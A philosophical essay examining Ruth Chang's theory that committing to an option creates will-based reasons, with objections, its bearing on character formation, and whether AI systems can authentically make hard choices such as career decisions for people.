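Actions and other events often create reasons. If you punch someone in the nose, you acquire a reason to make amends, and if a boulder falls into your path, you acquire a reason to swerve. Chang says that in such cases an event triggers an existing principle. She reserves the term "normative power" for something stronger, the capacity to make a fact into a reason by willing it to be one, without relying on such a principle.

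Chang's favourite comparison is with inventing a word. If you stipulate that "vallume" means beautiful light that is hidden, it has that meaning because you said so, but only for you. Likewise, a will-based reason is a reason only for the person who created it, so when the graduate commits to the excitement of philosophy, she gives nobody else a reason to study it.

One could reply that commitments work like punches, in that a principle gives people reasons to help those they have committed to. Chang thinks such a principle would conflict with itself. On her account, committing to someone means trying to create a reason by willing it. If the principle supplies the reason, that attempt rests on a mistake. The principle would then give reasons only to people who make this mistake, and someone who saw the situation clearly could never commit to anyone.

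This is ingenious, but it depends heavily on her description of what committed people are trying to do. Someone who resolves that Harry is the one may have no view about where her reasons will come from. And some things work only because someone is mistaken, as a placebo may help a patient who thinks it is medicine.

Chang also argues that created reasons would explain why it can make sense to keep deliberating after one's reasons seem to have run out. In *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity* (2009), her first statement of the view, someone must choose between becoming a philosopher and becoming a trapeze artist. After long thought, the chooser is practically certain that her reasons have run out, so deliberating further should be as irrational as continuing to check the kitchen lights. Yet it seems sensible for her to continue, and she may conclude that she has most reason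 to pursue one of the careers. Created reasons would explain how she can reach that conclusion. A sceptic will say that the chooser keeps deliberating because so much is at stake and she isn't as certain as she thinks.

Chang makes a similar point with the example of Jane, who must choose between painting and banking, a case on which reasonable people disagree. If Jane has most reason to become a banker, philosophers who think that all reasons rest on facts outside us may have to say that this is just how things are. Chang can explain it by saying that the given reasons were on a par and that Jane put her will behind financial security. Jane may have done so without realising it, while still thinking of herself as a free spirit who ought to paint. But this explanation is needed only if Jane does have most reason to choose one career, and someone could think instead that both are simply permissible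 for her.

The most recent of these arguments is about which choices we face at all. Chang pictures you on your couch, where you could be choosing between homework and coffee, between writing Oxfam a cheque and flying off to volunteer, or between the cinema and a party. If all reasons are given, the most you can say is that you had sufficient reason to face any of these choices and happened to face one. She finds this deeply unsatisfying, and says it would be compatible with a large AI machine randomly selecting which permissible choice each person on the planet faced at every moment. Most people would hate to live under such a machine, but that might be because it had taken over something that was theirs to decide. They can object to that without believing that anyone creates reasons.

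In *Hard Choices* she adds that her view may have a basis in the brain, since studies have found different brain activity when people follow external reasons than when they choose by some internal state. This is weak support, because an internal state could be a desire, and in any case brain scans can't show whether an act of will gives a person a reason.

### Could we will reasons for murder?

If willing creates reasons, it seems people could give themselves reasons to do terrible things. Samuel Clarke raised this objection against Thomas Hobbes three centuries ago. More recently, Gerald Cohen raised it against Christine Korsgaard, who traces all practical reasons to the will. Cohen's example is a Mafioso who wills himself reasons to shoot off a rival's kneecaps.

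Unlike Korsgaard, Chang doesn't have to find something within the will itself that forbids this. On her view, the given reasons already count decisively against the shooting, and nothing the Mafioso wills can overturn them. She accepts that his commitment may give him more reason to shoot than he would otherwise have had, so long as shooting can never become what he has most reason to do. It is easy, she says, to have some reason to do a thing.

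That answers Cohen, who was worried about what the Mafioso should do all things considered. But Chang's view still has uncomfortable results. She compares two women with violent husbands, only one of whom has committed to her husband. Both have most reason to leave, but the committed wife has less reason to leave than she would without the commitment. Chang thinks this may help explain why she stays. Many people would rather say that the commitment makes leaving harder for her without weakening her reasons to leave.

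In *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint*, Janis David Schaab (2019) describes a case that the priority of given reasons does not rule out. Jane commits to an ugly feature of banking, that it will let her disappoint poor people who apply for loans. Banking and painting are both permissible and the given reasons favour neither, so the priority rule does not stop Jane's nasty reason from making banking the career she has most reason to choose. Chang restricts which facts people can will to be reasons, but only on logical grounds. For example, the fact that you are wearing red shoes can't normally count in favour of giving up a kidney. A cruel reason is not illogical in that way, so this version of the objection still stands.

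### Is a commitment arbitrary?

Suppose we ask the graduate why she committed to excitement rather than security. If she has a reason, that reason seems to have settled the matter, not her will. If she has none, her commitment was as arbitrary as a coin toss.

Chang replies that given reasons can show whether it is worthwhile to create reasons at all, but they do not guide us in creating one reason rather than another. She thinks creating reasons is often worthwhile, because it gives us control over what we have most reason to do instead of leaving it to a coin flip. She says it is misguided to ask why you willed this and not that, like asking what reason you had to give an invented word one meaning and not another. Chang adds that other people may still think your commitment silly or imprudent. They mean that they would not have made it in your place, and there is no neutral standpoint from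 which to say that you made a mistake.

So Chang accepts that reasons do not guide the act of committing, and she denies that this is a defect. But reasons do not guide plumping either, and she places it outside rational choice. The difference must be that a person who commits puts herself into the choice and has a new reason afterwards.

I doubt that this fully meets the worry. If the graduate commits to excitement because of what she already cares about, her commitment is not arbitrary, but what she cares about seems to have guided it. If nothing about her led her to commit, it is hard to see how she put *herself* behind the choice. Chang's account of her own choice has the same difficulty. She told Tagesspiegel that she loved philosophy "and could commit to it", which sounds as though the love came first and gave her grounds to commit. Chang could answer that her love was already among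 the given reasons, and that it made her commitment understandable without dictating it. But she would then need to explain how something can make a commitment understandable without guiding it.

### Is it only a policy?

Perhaps the graduate has only adopted a policy of giving excitement extra weight when she thinks about her career, and all her reasons are ordinary ones that she didn't create. The philosopher Michael Bratman describes such policies as intentions to treat certain considerations as reasons when deliberating. Chang thinks they come closest to what she means by commitment.

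She replies with a dilemma. Suppose you adopt a policy of treating Harry's need for a kidney as a reason to give him yours. If his need isn't a reason for you, the policy is a kind of pretence, and a rational person would not give a consideration weight she knows it lacks. If his need is already a reason for you, the policy does not explain why it is one.

The dilemma works against anyone who says that a policy creates reasons, but it is less effective against someone who says that nothing creates them. On the latter view, your policy leads you to act in ways that cause Harry to rely on you, and his reliance gives you ordinary reasons to help. Chang accepts that plans can change our reasons in this indirect way.

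We can separate the two views with a case in which nothing has yet followed from the commitment. Suppose you silently committed to Harry last night. He doesn't know, you have done nothing about it, and this morning he needs a kidney. Chang must say that you now have a reason to give him one of your kidneys that you didn't have before you committed. A defender of policies will say that you only feel as if you do. My intuition about this case wavers, and I wouldn't base a theory of reasons on it.

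The comparison with inventing words does not help Chang here either. She concedes that stipulating a meaning is adopting a policy. If you later use the word differently, you break your own rule, but you may have had no reason to follow it. She says that willing a reason goes further because a person puts her "very agency" behind it. This distinguishes a commitment from a policy, but it doesn't explain how the extra involvement turns a fact into a reason, and Chang has not yet answered her critics on this point.

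The authorship argument may not need commitment to create a reason. Nobody else can adopt a policy or want something on the graduate's behalf, just as nobody else can commit on her behalf. If the defenders of policies are right, her career can still express something that only she could supply, but she would not have made philosophy the career she had most reason to choose.

### Do we have such powers because it is good to have them?

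Other philosophers accept that we have normative powers, such as the power to bind ourselves by promising, but explain them by their value. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, written for a symposium with the philosopher Victor Tadros, Chang reports his suggestion that values such as rights and duties can explain these powers. Seana Shiffrin argues that morally valuable relationships need the power to promise. Joseph Raz holds that a person has the normative power to change people's reasons for action in a particular way if it is good, all things considered, that she should be able to do so.

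Chang doubts some details of Shiffrin's and Raz's accounts. Against Shiffrin, she recalls the philosopher James Griffin saying he had not made a promise since he was twelve, because he made arrangements with people instead. Against Raz, she points out that people might abuse the power to promise so badly that it would be better if nobody had it, and we can't know in advance how they will use it.

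Chang's main complaint applies to all these accounts, including the one she attributes to Tadros. If a value or principle explains why your promise binds you, you decide only whether to promise, not what follows from it. Your reasons are no more "up to you" than your reason to make amends after punching someone. Raz says normative powers are valuable partly because they widen our choices, and Chang answers that having a baby does that too.

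This is fair if a normative power must give us a special freedom over our reasons. But Chang says she is largely stipulating what the term means, and someone who wants to understand promises need not be looking for that freedom. It may be enough for them that promising is valuable and that we can choose when to do it.

### Can you fail to live up to your own commitment?

Schaab accepts for the sake of argument that an act of will can create reasons. His main objection is that Chang's version makes it hard to see how anyone could go against such reasons. A real reason is something you can fail to respond to. But suppose the graduate commits to philosophy on Monday, loses her nerve, and enrols in law on Friday. If her reason exists only because she wills it, perhaps she has stopped willing it and so has not failed to respond to any reason. If other people were relying on her, that would show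 only that she had let them down, not that she had gone against the reason she created.

Schaab's remedy comes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall's work on the demands people make on one another. If Arnold is standing on Bella's foot, Bella has the authority to demand that he move. Ignoring her demand is different from being released from it. Schaab proposes that a person who commits makes such a demand on herself and holds herself accountable for meeting it. She can then fail to meet it without having released herself, which makes sense of the guilt people feel over abandoned projects.

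Darwall's account also offers an answer to the Mafioso case. He holds that a demand takes effect only if it respects everyone's equal standing as a person who can make demands. If commitments are demands on oneself, some immoral commitments never create a reason.

I think Chang can explain the graduate's failure without this machinery. On Friday, the graduate may still see the excitement of philosophy as her reason and be ashamed of having ignored it. If so, she is still committed and has let herself down. If philosophy no longer excites her, she has withdrawn her commitment. Schaab doubts that someone can decide against an option while still willing there to be a reason for it, but a frightened graduate seems to do just that.

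His proposal also has the drawback of turning every commitment into an obligation that people owe themselves. A person can be blamed for breaking an obligation even when something more important outweighed it. That may suit a vocation or a marriage, but *Hard Choices* extends commitment to haircuts and toaster ovens, and it is odd to think that a woman who once committed to short hair wrongs herself by growing it out.

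Schaab is still right that Chang's commitments bind rather loosely. Chang says you can undo one "even in the next moment" if you find you can't stand behind it any more. The graduate's reason to study philosophy therefore lasts only as long as she stands behind her commitment, and it may give her little support just when she loses her nerve.

### How strong is a created reason?

Chang's own argument for parity raises a further difficulty for using commitment to settle hard choices. Adding cream to the apple pie gave you one more reason to choose it, but the pie still did not taste better than the sorbet. When two options are on a par, an extra reason for one need not make it better than the other. Why, then, should a will-based reason settle the choice when adding cream did not?

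Chang says only that a commitment *may* give you most reason to choose an option. In her discussion of the laptop, she says the outcome depends on how the created reason relates to the given ones. She treats that relation as a separate question, but the answer matters. If the graduate's will also determines how strong her new reason is, it is odd that she can make it strong enough to settle a choice between careers on a par but never strong enough to outweigh even a slightly better option. Chang's priority rule forbids the latter but doesn't explain where the strength comes from. If the graduate's will does not determine the strength, she could commit fully to philosophy and find that the two careers were still on a par.

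## In what sense do choices form character?

Suppose the graduate commits to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, and this commitment gives her most reason to become a philosopher. Chang thinks she has then changed who she is as well as chosen a career.

### Rational identity

In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) says that people's responses to hard choices give each of them a distinctive "rational identity", meaning who they are in terms of what they have most reason to do. Suppose two graduates each face a hard choice between law and philosophy. If one commits to excitement and the other to security, their commitments make them people with most reason to follow different careers, even if the facts about law and philosophy are the same for both.

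In *how to think rationally*, Chang says that small choices, such as committing to a haircut, also "build our characters". You might commit to the ease of short hair, the flexibility of long hair, or the social meaning of a Mohawk. Chang says she doesn't commit to a haircut herself. She asks for something easy to look after and treats the styles as if they were equally good. But a male fashion model has to commit to one, she says, because his hair "says something about who he is".

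However, a choice can reveal something about a person without making him that way. The model's haircut may only show that he already cared about style. Chang needs the stronger claim that his commitment partly makes him who he is. In *Transformative Choices*, Chang (2015) defends that claim with an equally modest example. If a beach holiday and a mountain retreat are on a par for you, and you commit to some feature of the beach, you become "to that small extent, a beach person".

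Institutions can have rational identities too. In *3 Dogmas of Normativity*, Chang describes an institution choosing between candidates who are on a par. It may commit to diversity, or to how well a new person fits in with the existing staff, and its commitment helps make it the institution it is. An institution has no feelings, so a rational identity must be rather different from what we usually think of as a person's character.

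### What drifting does to a person

Chang sometimes criticizes drifting and sometimes encourages it. In RNZ's *How to make difficult decisions* (2016), she says that most people drift through life and "get buffeted about by circumstances". She told Cherwell that drifting when we could commit "would be a shame". But Maden (2025), in *Ruth Chang on Making Difficult Life Decisions*, reports her view that drifting for a while is normal and necessary. On the Then Do Better podcast, Chang recommends it to people who can't yet commit.

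Most of the people who write to Chang for help are in that position, she says. She tells them to try one option in a small way and find out whether they can stand behind it. She did this herself with law. A successful law student reads a scenario and quickly spots a dozen legal issues, but Chang would pick one, think about it philosophically, and miss the rest. She found she could not commit to being a lawyer, and this prepared her to commit to philosophy, which had looked too frightening a few years earlier.

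Chang objects to drifting blindly. Her example is a man whose father and grandfather worked on Wall Street, who takes the job a Wall Street firm hands him without ever standing behind it. She thinks his life lacks one kind of meaning.

It is less clear whether drifters form themselves. Chang says in *Hard Choices* that whether you commit or drift, you perform "an act of self-constitution". But two years earlier, in *Transformative Choices*, she wrote that when drifting transforms you, the transformation happens to you and is not something you do. Perhaps drifting makes you someone who has created no reason of her own in this choice, but it can also change you in many other ways. A woman who drifted into a law firm may, after ten years there, be cautious, argumentative and used to money, although she never committed to any of it.

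### Changed by the choice or by what follows

*Transformative Choices* distinguishes event-based transformative choices, in which something that happens after the choice changes you, from choice-based ones, in which the choosing itself changes you. Mike May's choice to have an operation that partly restored his sight after 43 years of blindness was event-based. He had broken downhill skiing records and invented a GPS system for blind people, but as a sighted man he struggled to pick out Coke cans in a shop. A Hollywood plastic surgeon who gives up her luxurious life to volunteer in a war zone makes a choice-based transformative choice if making it turns her into a different person, which may happen before she treats any patients there. Many choices change people in both ways.

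Chang develops this distinction in response to the philosophers L. A. Paul and Edna Ullmann-Margalit, both of whom she reads as describing event-based change. Paul is interested in experiences that you can't know until you have had them, such as having a child. On her view, because you can't know beforehand what the experience will be like for you, you can't put a value on it, and so you can't choose rationally by comparing its value with that of remaining childless. Paul suggests asking instead whether you want to *discover* what it is like.

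Ullmann-Margalit's problem can arise even for someone who knows how a choice will turn out. She describes a man who doesn't want to turn into the "boring type" who has children. He has a child, becomes as boring as the other parents he knows, and is happy. Before the birth he preferred to stay childless, and afterwards he prefers having the child. Ullmann-Margalit thinks he has no stable set of preferences by which to decide, so he can only make a leap of faith.

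Chang argues that people thinking of having a child know more than Paul allows. They have lived in families, perhaps kept pets, and can ask parents who resemble them. Much of the value of having a child also comes from things other than how it feels, such as the existence of a new person and the bond within the family. They can therefore make a rough estimate of parenthood's value, and know, for instance, that it is better than being skinned alive.

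A rough value can rule out a disaster, such as being skinned alive. But people deciding whether to have a child are comparing parenthood with a childless life, and a rough value may not tell them which would be better for them. Chang thinks that for many people the two are on a par. Paul could answer that they seem so only because we don't know enough about one of them. The same dispute about ignorance arose over careers.

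Chang replies to Ullmann-Margalit that you can choose by your present preferences, as long as they account for what you expect to want later. If the man learns that many reluctant parents end up delighted, he may decide now that the risk is worth taking. He could also put off the decision or break it into smaller steps. This is sensible, but it lets his present self decide how much his future self's wishes should count, and Ullmann-Margalit could ask what entitles his present self to do that.

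Chang's larger objection to event-based accounts of transformative choice is that they leave out the role of choosing. A child conceived by accident can change a parent as much as a planned one. On her own account, you transform yourself by committing. Committing adds to your will-based reasons, which together make up what she calls your "normative character". This character can change while your deepest principles stay the same. A woman who moves to the country may keep all her moral beliefs but change from an overcommitted multitasker into someone who sits on a porch swing and enjoys the sunset.

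In this example, the woman's reasons can change before her behavior does. When she commits to a slower life, she may at once have more reason to sit on the porch, but she could still spend her first six months there answering emails.

### Reasons can change at once, dispositions cannot

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes how character forms gradually. He says that people become just by doing just acts and brave by doing brave ones, as they become builders by building and lyre players by playing the lyre. Repeated acts form a stable disposition to act and feel in certain ways.

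Aristotle considers the objection that you must already be just to do the just acts that make you just. He answers that a beginner can do what a just person would do, perhaps because somebody told her to. To act *as* a just person does, she must know what she is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and settled state. So a single brave act does not make anyone brave, however hard it was.

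Having a reason to do something is different from being disposed to do it. When her daughter is born, a new parent gains reasons to feed and comfort the child, whether or not she is a patient person. Becoming patient may take her months of broken nights, and some parents never do. Similarly, if Chang is right, the graduate has a new reason to do philosophy as soon as she commits to it, but she does not yet have the habit of staying with a difficult argument or the ability to recognize a bad one.

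A person's reasons can change in one act, while her dispositions change through repetition. This would be true even if nobody could create a reason by willing it. The birth of a child changes the parent's reasons without any act of commitment, and the graduate who enrols on a course has new obligations by the end of the day.

Chang and Aristotle also view action without deliberation differently. On the Then Do Better podcast, Chang cites research suggesting that about 40% of what people do in a day is automatic, and says she is "trying to fight against that". Aristotle thinks that what a person does without deliberating can be some of the best evidence of her character. In his view, courage shows more clearly in sudden alarms than in dangers we foresee, because a sudden alarm leaves no time to calculate.

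### Sartre's student

In his lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, Sartre describes a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. As Sartre tells it, the student had neither settled dispositions nor prior values to guide him. His brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, his father was inclined to collaborate, and his mother lived only for him. The Christian command to love his neighbour didn't settle whether that meant his mother or his fellow fighters. He couldn't rely on his feelings either, because he could show that he loved his mother enough to stay only by staying. Sartre told him that he was free and had to choose.

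In the interview *the existentialist of hard choices*, Richard Marshall suggested to Chang that she was a closet existentialist, and she answered "In a way, yes". She agrees with Sartre that an act of will can settle some choices, but she thinks we make ourselves into chocoholics or do-gooders in "an already-existing normative landscape". On this view, Sartre's student, who was torn between his mother and his country, had reasons to choose each of them before he chose anything. This describes the student better than Sartre does, because he would have had nothing to agonise about if neither had already mattered to him.

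Sartre also denies that anyone has a fixed nature. A coward has made himself a coward by what he has done, and he can always stop being one. Chang's view comes close to this, because she lets us undo a commitment in the next moment. If your will-based reasons make up your normative character, you could be a beach person at noon and a mountain person at one o'clock, though few people would call that a change of character.

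Chang told RNZ that people who keep flitting from one thing to another are "as bad as drifters", because they never put their agency behind anything. But they might sincerely commit at each moment. They lack constancy, which no single commitment can supply.

### Callard on aspiration

The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks that people can make themselves into someone new through work over time, which she calls aspiration. An aspirant is trying to acquire a value that she does not yet fully grasp. The graduate might be an aspirant if a good teacher has convinced her that something in philosophy is worth caring about, though she can't yet say what. She struggles to stay interested, and tries to get it right without knowing exactly what that involves.

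In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) begins by adapting a paradox from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a person's new value follows from values she already has, she is only working out the implications of who she was. If it has no connection to her old values, the change is not her own doing. Either way, she has not created a new self.

Callard's solution is that the aspirant looks up to the person she is trying to become, and the values of this future self set the standard for her present efforts. This reverses the authority we tend to imagine, in which the present self decides what the future self should be like. The graduate's early essays succeed or fail by standards that she will understand only later. Her present desires and ideas still cause what she does, so the future doesn't have to cause the past, but we judge those desires and ideas by where they are leading.

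Chang's account covers less of this process. When the graduate commits to the excitement of philosophy, she already sees that excitement as good, so she gives more weight to something she values rather than acquiring a new value. Callard argues that we can't create values in ourselves by endorsing a way of being, because we can endorse only what we already value. Chang could reply that she promised new reasons, not new values, and that new reasons are enough for a new rational identity. But after twenty years in philosophy the graduate will probably care about questions she could not have understood when she chose it, and her original commitment can't explain how she came to care about them.

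Callard also says she isn't interested in minor changes such as dyeing one's hair. She would count the model's new haircut as part of creating himself only if it came from learning to care about something new.

### Which of these is character?

The word "character" fits dispositions better than it fits reasons. When we call a friend loyal, we mean that we can expect her to notice when we are in trouble and to come. We don't mean only that she has reason to come, because a disloyal friend may have the same reason. Likewise, a man may have most reason to write philosophy and still spend every morning avoiding it. "Rational identity" is a good name for what he has gained by committing to philosophy, and it doesn't suggest that he has also gained a philosopher's habits.

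Chang does not need to appeal to dispositions if she claims only that a commitment changes what a person has most reason to do, but she often claims more. She told RNZ that someone committed to becoming a neurosurgeon will see the hardship of medical school as a challenge, while someone without that commitment will see it as evidence that she took a wrong turn. She says that your desires follow your commitment, "not the other way around". She also describes an elderly couple, both artists, who wrote to her that they had not faced a hard choice since their twenties. Chang thinks that people who commit as they did will face fewer hard choices, because they have already made themselves into certain types of people.

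These are claims about what people come to notice, want and do, and some of them are probably true of many people. But an act of will cannot guarantee any of them. Plenty of students have committed to medicine and hated it within months. Chang offers only examples, and finding out how often desires follow commitments would require studying people over time.

People's dispositions also matter before they commit to anything. Chang (2014), in *How To Make Hard Choices*, recalls that being a lawyer was not who she was, but she had not yet committed to philosophy. If our commitments alone make us who we are, it is hard to see what law failed to fit. Most likely, she already preferred thinking hard about one issue to spotting a dozen, and this limited what she could commit to.

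Sometimes dispositions are also our only evidence of a commitment. Chang mentions a man who thinks of himself as a swinging bachelor but would sacrifice his life for the person he has lived with for decades. She says he has committed without knowing it. Nobody could name the day he committed, and we can tell that he has only from how he lives and what he would do.

So Chang needs both ideas. Of the arguments about AI, the authorship argument is mainly about rational identity, so it can apply to a single choice of career. The practice argument is about dispositions, which one choice rarely changes much.

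### Upbringing, luck and circumstance

Both ideas face the objection that other things form us far more than our decisions do. By the time the graduate chooses a career, her parents and teachers have spent two decades shaping what she notices and enjoys. Which country she grew up in and whether she could go to college were matters of luck. Someone who has to take the first job they are offered never gets to choose between law and philosophy.

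This is a strong objection about dispositions. Aristotle himself says that the habits we form from childhood make all the difference. How much our own choices add is a question for psychologists, and neither Chang nor Callard tries to measure it. Chang told RNZ that it is "very rare" to find someone who is really the author of their own life, so she concedes that something else shapes most lives.

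Callard has a partial answer. She accepts that parents, teachers and lovers transform people, but says they typically can't do so unless the person takes part. A piano teacher can choose the pieces and correct the fingering, but she can't make a pupil love music if he never tries to hear what is good in it. This seems right about adults and older children, but it is less convincing about a three-year-old, who picks up fears and manners at home long before he can aspire to anything.

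The objection has less force against rational identity. Chang told Marshall that she doesn't think we can escape causal determinism, if it is true. Even if the graduate's upbringing fully explains why she committed to excitement, her commitment could still be what gives her a new reason. Similarly, your upbringing may explain why you made a promise, but you have to keep it because you promised.

Even so, it matters how a person came to commit. In *Transformative Choices*, Chang doubts that the general policies a person lives by can define who she is, partly because she might have them only as a result of brainwashing. The same could be true of her commitments. Suppose a couple raise their son from the age of five to want to be a doctor, and at eighteen he puts his whole will behind medicine. He isn't drifting, and by Chang's account he has created his own reason to become a doctor. But he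 also seems to have become the version of himself that his parents wanted, which is the danger Chang described to Cherwell.

The philosopher Jean Hampton, whom Callard discusses, adds a condition that might help. She says authoring yourself means developing traits that you want, not ones that "others prefer that you want". Her condition doesn't settle the son's case, because he wants to be a doctor and his parents wanted him to want it. Chang must either accept that the son is the author of his life or say what authorship requires besides commitment.

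## Can a machine make a hard choice for you?

An AI agent can accept the graduate's place to study philosophy and turn down the one at law school. In that sense a machine can certainly make the choice. The authorship argument concerns what is still missing afterwards, even if the agent did nothing foolish. With Chang's account of commitment filling in the details, it runs like this:

1. Law and philosophy are on a par for the graduate, so her given reasons do not settle which career she should take.
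2. When options are on a par, a person can come to have most reason to take one of them by committing to some feature of it.
3. A commitment creates a will-based reason only because the person herself actually puts her will behind that feature.
4. When a machine selects a career for the graduate, its selection does not put her will behind anything.
5. So if she simply acts on the selection, she has no more reason to take that career than the other, and she has not made herself someone who does.

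People who doubt that willing can create reasons will reject line 2. If they are wrong, the rest follows fairly easily, but the conclusion is weaker than it may sound. It doesn't imply that the machine chose badly, because the graduate's given reasons permit either career. By this argument alone, letting an AI pick your career is about as objectionable as drifting into one. A drifter also acts without a will-based reason, and *Hard Choices* counts drifting as a rational response to parity.

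The graduate can also commit later. Chang says you can commit to building a life with George even if he has only ever been a casual fling. Similarly, the graduate could commit to philosophy halfway through a course that an AI agent chose for her. But she may lose something by waiting, because on Chang's account a commitment can settle a choice only while the given reasons leave it open. After ten years at a law firm, with a mortgage and colleagues who rely on her, she may have much stronger given reasons to stay than to leave. She could still commit to philosophy, but that would no longer make it the career she had most reason to pursue.

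### Parents who choose well

In 2026 Cherwell's interviewer suggested to Chang that even if AI systems mishandle hard choices, their decisions will be fine in easy ones, which are most choices. Chang replied with her comparison to well-meaning parents, whose child becomes their version of himself if he follows all their plans. By the interviewer's account, she said it would not be irrational for the child to go along with his parents where the options are on a par, but that a child who listens to them on everything gives up some of his rational agency.

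The comparison shows that something can be lost even when each of the parents' choices is as good as any the child could have made. The loss can also build up. A man whose mother chose his career still has plenty of life left to shape, but he has much less if his parents also chose his wife and his city.

Chang's reply doesn't quite answer the interviewer. If medicine is the better career for the child, the choice is easy, and he has most reason to take it whether or not he commits to anything. Her reply works only if a large share of the choices that matter are hard, which she believes.

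Chang also thinks that what might be acceptable from parents is a bad idea from AI. In the interview, she explains this with the distortion argument and adds that acting on forced rankings at scale leads to misalignment, meaning that the machine's values diverge from ours. The authorship argument gives no reason to object more to an AI than to a parent, since a mother cannot commit on her son's behalf either.

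A son may also care about his parents' hopes for him and can put his will behind honouring what they gave up, whereas a chatbot's recommendation comes with no such hopes. Another family will have different plans for its own son, but the same chatbot may advise both sons.

### A machine that knows what you would choose

Suppose an assistant has read everything the graduate ever wrote, and its predictions about her are never wrong. It predicts that if she spent the summer thinking, she would commit in September to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, so in June it enrols her on a philosophy course. She gets the career she would have chosen, three months sooner and without the worry.

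At an Oxford colloquium in February 2025, Chang accepted that machines can predict how we would commit in a hard choice, according to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*. But she said that unless we actually commit, their values and ours will become misaligned. If Tom, Dick and Harry are on a par as partners, she said, committing to Harry makes him the best person for you to spend your life with. If you only drift into a relationship with him, he remains on a par with the others. So a machine that ranks Harry first because you would commit to him is wrong if you have not yet done so.

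A bank may know for certain that you would sign a loan agreement if a clerk put it in front of you, but you owe nothing until you sign. Likewise, the forecast in June may be perfect, but the reason the graduate would create in September does not exist.

This reply works only if commitments create reasons rather than reveal them. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, which draws on Chang, says that someone facing a hard choice has to consider which aspects of the options are more important to him or her. If there is already a fact about which aspects are more important to the graduate, a good enough predictor could report it to her. That fact would then belong on her yellow pad with the other given reasons, and the two careers might turn out not to be on a par. Chang therefore needs the graduate to settle which aspects are more important to her by willing.

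Chang's account also implies, surprisingly, that nothing is missing by August if the graduate finds out in July, is delighted, and puts her will behind philosophy at once. She then has the same will-based reason as if she had committed unaided. Many people would still feel that the machine wronged her in June. If so, they object to its acting without asking her. That objection doesn't depend on parity or created reasons, because they would object just as much if philosophy had been clearly the better career.

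The assistant could tell her its forecast and let her enroll herself. But then she might commit to philosophy because it had predicted she would. Villiger cites a related point from the philosopher Sharadin, that a system that predicts preferences can become more accurate by changing what people want as well as by learning it. If a streaming service keeps recommending one type of film, a viewer may come to like it, since people tend to grow fonder of what they see often.

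Real predictors are far from perfect, and parity makes prediction harder. Villiger points out that if tennis and football are on a par for you and you commit to tennis, you will choose tennis again next time, as if you had always preferred it. If you drift, your choices will look like indifference. A machine that learns only from behaviour therefore can't tell parity from preference or indifference.

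He is also sceptical of the "personalized patient preference predictor", a tool that some bioethicists have proposed for patients who can't speak for themselves. It would use a patient's emails and social media posts to estimate which treatment she would want. Villiger argues that personal data predicts nothing without a generalisation, such as that people who watch more baby videos will value parenthood more. He thinks that for an experience she has never had, the tool can only place her in a narrower group of similar people. But the authorship argument gives little reason to object to using it for an unconscious patient, because she cannot commit to anything, so the forecast doesn't replace a commitment she could have made.

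### Goodman's hard limit

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that parity puts some decisions beyond AI. He says machine learning always needs an objective function, a formula that turns the good and bad in a result into a single number. In supervised learning, the number measures how far predictions are from the right answers. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and learns which bring the most reward. The computer scientist Rich Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising a reward of this kind.

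Since no pair of scores can represent two careers as on a par, Goodman concludes that we should not expect AI to resolve the choice between them.

Goodman uses the same reasoning against the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who proposes that machines learn what people value by watching them choose and working out which reward function their choices maximise. Goodman replies that people have no such function, because the graduate's preference between law and philosophy may not be settled until she chooses. He cites psychological research in which people reversed their preferences depending on whether they had to choose between options or put a price on them. The research suggests that people often form preferences on the spot. But they could do that whether the options were on a par, equally good or just unfamiliar, so it is not evidence for parity in particular.

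Goodman's main example is a hiring algorithm that should be fair to men and women. Some people think fairness means applying the same rules to everyone, and others care more about the results. Researchers have proposed more than twenty mathematical definitions of fairness, and some of the most appealing conditions generally can't all hold at once. Goodman thinks some conceptions of fairness are on a par, so someone has to commit to one, and only people can do that. He says delegating such a decision to AI is "not only impossible, it is unconscionable".

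Two definitions can conflict without being on a par, since one may be better for hiring and the other for granting bail. It is also odd to call delegation both impossible and unconscionable, because nobody can do wrong by doing something that can't be done. But people can let a machine's output stand in for a commitment that nobody has made, and Goodman's moral complaint is best understood as an objection to that. He cites Hannah Arendt on people who fell in line with the Nazis without conviction, to show that drifting can be evil when the ethical stakes are high. That seems right, but it doesn't apply to the graduate, who does no wrong by entering either career.

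Goodman thinks a machine cannot commit to a conception of fairness, but he also allows that once people have done so, engineers can build that conception into an AI system, which can then apply it.

### Does the limit depend on an objective function?

Wang (2025) complains in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that Goodman and Chang never specify which kind of AI they mean and do not discuss advanced large language models.

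Some systems fit Goodman's description well. Wang's example is the software that plans a self-driving car's path. It scores each possible path on safety, comfort, progress and energy use. It then combines the scores using weights engineers chose and takes the path with the best total, so software like this cannot find two paths on a par.

Wang's argument about systems that optimise does not apply directly to language models because, as he points out, they can consider several objectives and reply that a choice is hard. Developers still use objective functions to train these models, and often reward the answers that people prefer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes aligning AI with human preferences as the dominant practice, and criticises it. But the scores used in this training rank answers rather than careers, so "Neither career is better for you" can get the highest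 score. If the people who rate answers like firm recommendations, they may train the assistant to give them, but that is a fault in the ratings, and the system can still express that neither option is better.

So many planning and ranking systems still use a fixed objective function to score the options themselves, but the assistant the graduate is likely to consult doesn't. This affects the distortion argument but not the authorship argument, which applies even if the assistant correctly reports that law and philosophy are on a par.

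### Does it matter whether machines have a will?

Laitinen and Sahlgren (2022), in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, reach a conclusion close to Goodman's without relying on an objective function. They say a robot may end up doing one thing rather than another, but that it has no will to exercise and no personal autonomy for others to respect. Its choices therefore don't create reasons the way a person's promises and commitments do. They say little to defend this, and some philosophers would dispute it. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* argues that anything with a capacity it calls meta-reflection can have normative commitments, and does not exclude artificial systems.

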